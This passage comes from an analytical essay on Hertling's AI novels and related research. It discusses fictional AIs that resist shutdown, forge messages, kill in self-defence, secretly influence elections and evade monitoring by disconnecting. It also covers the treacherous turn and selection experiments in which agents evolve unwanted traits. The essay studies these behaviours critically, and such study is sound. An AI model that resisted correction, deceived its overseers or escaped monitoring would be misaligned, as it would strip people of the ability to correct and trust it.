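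*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this dispute. The researchers set up populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions a language model had rewritten from those of the most profitable survivors.

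In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but each token (a short piece of text) that an agent wrote cost one unit. An agent that used 309 tokens, the average in the first round, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Nobody had asked for wrong answers, and the agents could not have planned this, since they had no memory or feedback and did not know the payment rule.

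This experiment was small, the researchers knew beforehand that writing and accuracy were linked, and the result was bad arithmetic rather than an attempt to gain power. Still, it shows that people who set the terms of selection can get a trait they never wanted. Boudry and Friederich are right that the three conditions alone don't make AI selfish, but a developer's control over copying is a weaker safeguard than their comparison with domestication suggests.

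The Phage falls outside most of this dispute because nobody controls its reproduction once Alexis has uploaded it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs that "go feral" in this way would be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) observe in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry agrees with them about the threat from uncontrolled evolution and disputes only how close that threat is.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers computer viruses the closest real thing to feral AI. Some already alter their own code, yet decades of competition with antivirus software have produced no real catastrophe, because defenders catch up long before a virus reaches every computer. He accepts that imperfect countermeasures would breed resistance, as the scanners do in the worked example. But the Phage has to beat nearly every defender on earth in one night, which no virus has come close to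 doing.

### Many AIs or one

Prisco found Hertling's picture of many AIs more plausible than the single AI that suddenly outclasses everyone in many accounts of AI risk. Hendrycks does too, and expects AIs to grow in number as they gradually improve. Different users will want different systems, and a group of specialists can outperform a generalist.

Those reasons don't fit the Phage, which has no users and becomes intelligent very quickly. A sudden leap in intelligence favours a single AI only if it happens in one place. The Phage produces many AIs because the virus is already everywhere when it becomes intelligent, and its copies have evolved along different paths.

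It is less clear whether such a population would stay varied. Pilgrim and colleagues found that in eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. In the market that punished errors, about five founding lineages survived on average. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Fierce competition might leave thousands of near-identical AIs instead of tribes with their own customs.

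The trade and the reputations are easier to defend. An AI that cheats a trading partner gains once, and then others refuse to deal with it. Hendrycks thinks cooperation of this kind could well develop among AIs, but doubts that it would include people, who would soon have little to offer in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. But AI reproduction in that model depends on what humans give back, whereas the Phage takes the computers it needs.

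Having many AIs might also protect people, if most of them joined forces against a dangerous one. Hendrycks calls such an alliance a Leviathan, and warns that it would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if the members colluded against humans. Hertling's AIs never form a Leviathan. Some see the advantages of trading with people, but the most aggressive declare war on ELOPe and humanity anyway.

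## ELOPe as protector, and whether it should have been stopped

ELOPe fights on the human side in that war. People end the fighting by shutting down the Mesh, the decentralised network that has largely replaced the internet, and the shutdown destroys ELOPe along with the AIs it was fighting. By then ELOPe has spent ten years as a mostly kind and carefully hidden influence on human affairs. Its makers had let it keep running even though it had forged email and later killed people.

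### What ELOPe did

In the first novel, David tries to remove his instruction but, according to Wayland, finds he no longer can. He, Mike and the auditor Gene Keyes take increasingly drastic steps to shut ELOPe down, and it blocks every one. Wayland still thought ELOPe "fairly benign", though willing to kill in what it took to be self-defence.

As the team prepares for a last attempt to stop ELOPe, Mike sees from a pattern in the news that it is helping to bring about peace agreements and steadying the financial markets. Hertling ends his synopsis by asking whether the three can win, "or should they even try?" In the novel, the three stop fighting ELOPe and keep it secret.

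Ten years later, ELOPe has its own company, which Mike runs, and a personality that reminds Wayland of a very clever teenager. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, and according to Fourmilab, ELOPe undoubtedly helped. ELOPe, which began as an email tool and once persuaded executives to hand over 5,000 servers, may have also influenced voters.

ELOPe pursues peace although nobody asked it to. The simplest explanation is that wars and market crashes are bad for data centres and for the company that pays for them. If so, peace is an instrumental goal for ELOPe, just as the extra servers were.

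### Was the truce a good idea?

Every attempt the team had made to stop ELOPe had failed. ELOPe had weapons and could read their email, while the team had Gene's print-outs. Another attempt would probably have failed too, and attacking a system that kills in self-defence was the most likely way to get somebody killed. Success would also have endangered the peace agreements, if they really depended on ELOPe.

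ELOPe is also a useful guard against criminal software. But by shrinking Alexis's botnet, it sets off the threats that make Leon write the Phage, and so unintentionally helps cause the worst attack in the story.

One reason to doubt the truce is that Mike got the good news from press reports. ELOPe could rewrite any message that passed through Avogadro's email service, which many journalists presumably used. It had impersonated executives, and it could also have made the coverage of a peace conference more favorable.

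Even if every agreement was real, three people had no right to accept the arrangement for everyone else. People who didn't know that ELOPe existed couldn't object to it. As David had discovered, no one could correct it either, so people would have no remedy if its aims ever turned against them.

The truce was also less cautious than it looked. The team could in principle start fighting again whenever ELOPe misbehaved, but that option got worse every year because ELOPe used those ten years to acquire its own data centres and help create the Mesh.

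### If ELOPe were only waiting

Suppose ELOPe cared nothing for people and was waiting until it could manage without them. Until then it would need them to run power stations and make computer chips, so it would keep the peace, calm the markets and try not to alarm anyone. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the next step the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak attacks once it is strong enough to win.

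The good news should have reassured Mike very little. To use invented numbers, if he starts with a 30% suspicion that ELOPe is waiting, he might think a friendly ELOPe would produce this kind of news 99% of the time and a waiting one 95% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence, giving 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 for friendly and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for waiting. Dividing 0.285 by the total of 0.978 gives 29%, so his suspicion falls by only one percentage point.

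Ten quiet years could be much better evidence. If a waiting ELOPe had a 20% chance of attacking in any given year, it would have only about an 11% chance of going ten years without an attack, and Mike's original 30% would fall to about 4%. But if ELOPe were waiting for a particular condition, such as robots that can repair power stations, it would have almost no chance of attacking before that condition was met, so the ten years should barely change his estimate.

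The same question weakens the case against ELOPe. A friendly ELOPe that believed it was preventing wars might also have deceived and fought the three people trying to destroy it. Its misconduct shows that it will harm people to protect itself, which is alarming, but it doesn't show that ELOPe plans to get rid of them.

The danger of another attack was real whether ELOPe was friendly or only waiting for its chance, and in either case the team had no way to correct it. They were probably right not to start a fight they expected to lose, but they were wrong to treat the truce as the end of the matter. They could have used it to ask ELOPe to remove the weapons or let outsiders inspect its code, which an ELOPe that was only waiting would hate to do. A refusal would have proved little, because a friendly ELOPe might also want to protect itself. An agreement would have been better evidence that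 ELOPe was friendly than ten years of good news.

### Is kindness a matter of luck?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill doesn't determine what the goal is. A chess program searches for the moves that lead to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as skillfully for the quickest way to lose.

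If the thesis is right, ELOPe's intelligence gives no reason to expect it to be kind. Its kindness came from a goal that David wrote in one night for another purpose, and that happened to fit well with peace. An ELOPe told to maximise the number of emails people send might have had a reason to cause crises, since people write more emails during them.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that most real AIs will have bad goals. Developers who train a system to be considerate may well succeed. Humanity was lucky with ELOPe because nobody had tried to make it considerate. Some philosophers reject the thesis itself. They hold that a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, in which case a more intelligent ELOPe would be morally better. Their view requires moral truths that can motivate any rational agent, whatever it wants, and philosophers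 have argued for centuries about whether such truths exist.

A more practical objection is that an AI can benefit from cooperation whatever its goals are. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue this in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They worry about a standoff in which humans and AIs each have a reason to strike first. They propose letting AIs own property and make enforceable contracts, so that both sides would have continuing gains from trade to lose in a war. Even an AI that does everything better than people could gain by leaving some work to them and spending its time where its advantage is greatest.

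If an AI values victory over humanity at 100, defeat at zero and continued cooperation at 60, attacking has an expected value of 100 × *p*, where *p* is its chance of winning. It therefore does better to cooperate unless *p* is above 60%. This gives the AI a good reason to keep the peace, even if it cares only about email.

This reason is less comforting than kindness, because the AI's chance of winning may rise as it acquires computers and robots, and the value of cooperation may fall as it needs people less. Salib and Goldstein's argument also doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, since it is meant to work for almost any goal. On their account, ELOPe's good behaviour depends less on luck but still depends on circumstances that can change.

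### A protector built on purpose

Goertzel, whose criticism of Bostrom came up earlier, asked in a 2012 article whether humanity should deliberately build a protector, a global "AI Nanny" that would delay the singularity until people understand it better. He offered the idea for discussion and did not claim to be sure of it.

The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its mission. Goertzel also specified that it should not rapidly increase its own intelligence or change its built-in goals. It should avoid anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years it would have to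 hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

ELOPe has many of the Nanny's powers but none of its limits. Its secrecy alone would probably break the rule about majorities, because most people would surely object to a hidden program that tampers with their email and perhaps their elections.

But writing the rule down would not ensure that it works. The Nanny itself has to predict what a majority would oppose, and an AI as persuasive as ELOPe could satisfy the rule by changing people's minds first. The ban on changing the Nanny's goals protects them from corruption, but also preserves any mistakes in them. David's single instruction left out most of what he cared about. Goertzel's list is far more careful, but the machine still has to understand each item as people do.

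### Losing influence without an attack

Anyone who asks whether ELOPe was waiting assumes that the danger is an attack. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without an attack. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power as well as jobs. Each loss makes the next more likely, because companies that earn their money without workers can use it to lobby for rules that suit them.

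During ELOPe's ten good years, nobody suffers an attack and the world is more peaceful. But a hidden AI is influencing treaties and, it seems, choosing presidents, and people have less say in their own affairs than they think.

Hertling worried about part of this in an essay on job losses. He expected machines to do most jobs within 25 to 50 years, and proposed retraining people on full pay, making better use of things that are not scarce, such as empty houses, and eventually introducing a basic income. By the time of *The Last Firewall*, according to Fourmilab, half the population is unemployed, a guaranteed income has ended poverty, and people are free to live as they like.

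A basic income replaces wages but not workers' power to strike. If Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues are right, the people who receive it depend on the goodwill of institutions that no longer need them. Pensioners arguably do well out of politics without working, since they have votes, and obedient AIs could help ordinary people use their votes better. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and nobody knows how long a right to an income would last once almost no one worked to pay for it.

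### AIs with licences

People in the novels learn from ELOPe and the Phage. They remember the period after the war as the Year of No Internet, and when they rebuild AI they give it ethical safeguards. Mike and Leon, who made the two accidental AIs, run the new Institute for Applied Ethics and are responsible for preventing another.

Every AI must have a licence from the Institute, which also sets incentives to respect human values. The AIs also watch and rate one another, and only those that are trustworthy and contribute to human society may become more powerful. This mutual surveillance is essential because by 2035 the most capable AIs are a thousand times as intelligent as people, and a human inspector could hardly follow what they were doing.

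The reputation system depends on AIs being observed, and Adam, the villain of *The Last Firewall*, escapes control by cutting himself off from the global network. The Institute sends a team to investigate a series of murders, and the team disappears. Even an AI that stayed connected could earn a high score by behaving well until it no longer needed the score, so the Institute faces the problem Mike had with ELOPe on a much larger scale.

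After Adam, the United States turns from supervision to prohibition, and China joins it. Fourmilab puts the share of the world economy that runs on AI at about 80%, so the ban is ruinous and many people die. It also shuts off millions of people who had uploaded their minds to computers. After the destruction of Miami, governments impose a worldwide limit that leaves the remaining AIs with a fraction of their former intelligence. (Some of Hertling's readers put the American ban after Miami instead.)

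XOR, the hostile group of AIs, repeatedly calculates whether AIs are more likely to survive if they attack humanity, and eventually concludes that they are. The restrictions presumably contribute to this change. In the example above, if they reduce the value of cooperation from 60 to 30, an attack becomes worthwhile at a 30% chance of winning instead of 60%. A restriction can still make people safer if it reduces the AIs' chance of winning by more than it lowers this threshold, but XOR has enough computing power left to organise.

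Fourmilab also raises the moral objection that keeping these AIs permanently obedient looks like slavery if they are people's equals or superiors. In Hertling's story this is also a practical problem, because AIs with nothing left to lose have no reason to negotiate.

In this series, therefore, a deliberately designed AI is not guaranteed to be safer than an accidental one. Adam and XOR arise in a world of licences and safeguards, and both are worse for people than ELOPe, which arose without any. Admittedly, a thriller's plot usually depends on safeguards failing.

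### What Hertling feared

Hertling's own statements are usually less dramatic than his plots, but he called DARPA's contest for automated cyber defence "scary". He worried that a defensive program might answer a virus with a virus of its own, or shut down parts of the internet to stop an infection, and that both sides would act too fast for people to intervene. The contest ran safely in 2016, when seven machines attacked and defended one another on an isolated network. His worry better fits the events of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

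In a 2014 list of recommended novels, Hertling described Warwick Collins's *Computer One* as a compelling argument that AI would probably try to wipe out humans before they could act against it. Later that year he dismissed killer robots as hardly worth discussing. Either he had changed his mind or he thought the argument worked better as a story than as a forecast.

Danaylov lists the need to create AGI and a kill switch for the internet among the topics of Hertling's 2015 interview. *A.I. Apocalypse* illustrates the harm such a switch might do. Shutting down the Mesh ends the war, but also takes away a network everyone depends on and kills the one AI defending them.

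A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies build a narrower kind of switch into their AI systems. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens its case against the bill with a rogue AI that has locked its controllers out of their own servers, much as ELOPe does. The same opponents, in an extract from University of Florida (2026), reply that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". They would prefer rigorous testing and secure design, and think the switch would create new dangers for infrastructure. The concern about infrastructure deserves an answer, since whoever steals a switch can use it. The resemblance to science fiction is a much weaker objection, because a danger that appears in a novel can still be real.

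### Fiction as evidence

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating films and novels as if they were past cases to learn from. An author picks one outcome, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many. Readers who know that a story is invented may still start from it when they think about the future.

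Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. In the novel, ELOPe turns from a writing aid into a planner, then defeats every attempt to stop it, and then proves benign. If each step had a one in five chance given the ones before, all three would happen less than 1% of the time.

In *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity*, Hertling (2014) defended the genre against researchers who scoffed at it. He argued that stories let people explore an idea's consequences, and that familiarity makes them less hysterical about AI. He also recommended fiction because it can teach people without setting off their defences against new information. It is odd for ELOPe's creator to count this as an advantage, since false ideas get past those defences as easily as true ones.

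His point about exploring consequences is better. A case that could happen is enough to reveal a flaw in an argument, however unlikely the case is. For example, ten years of apparent good behaviour wouldn't show that an AI is safe, because the AI could have produced the evidence itself, just as ELOPe could have written the good news that Mike reads. This objection would hold even if nothing like ELOPe ever existed.
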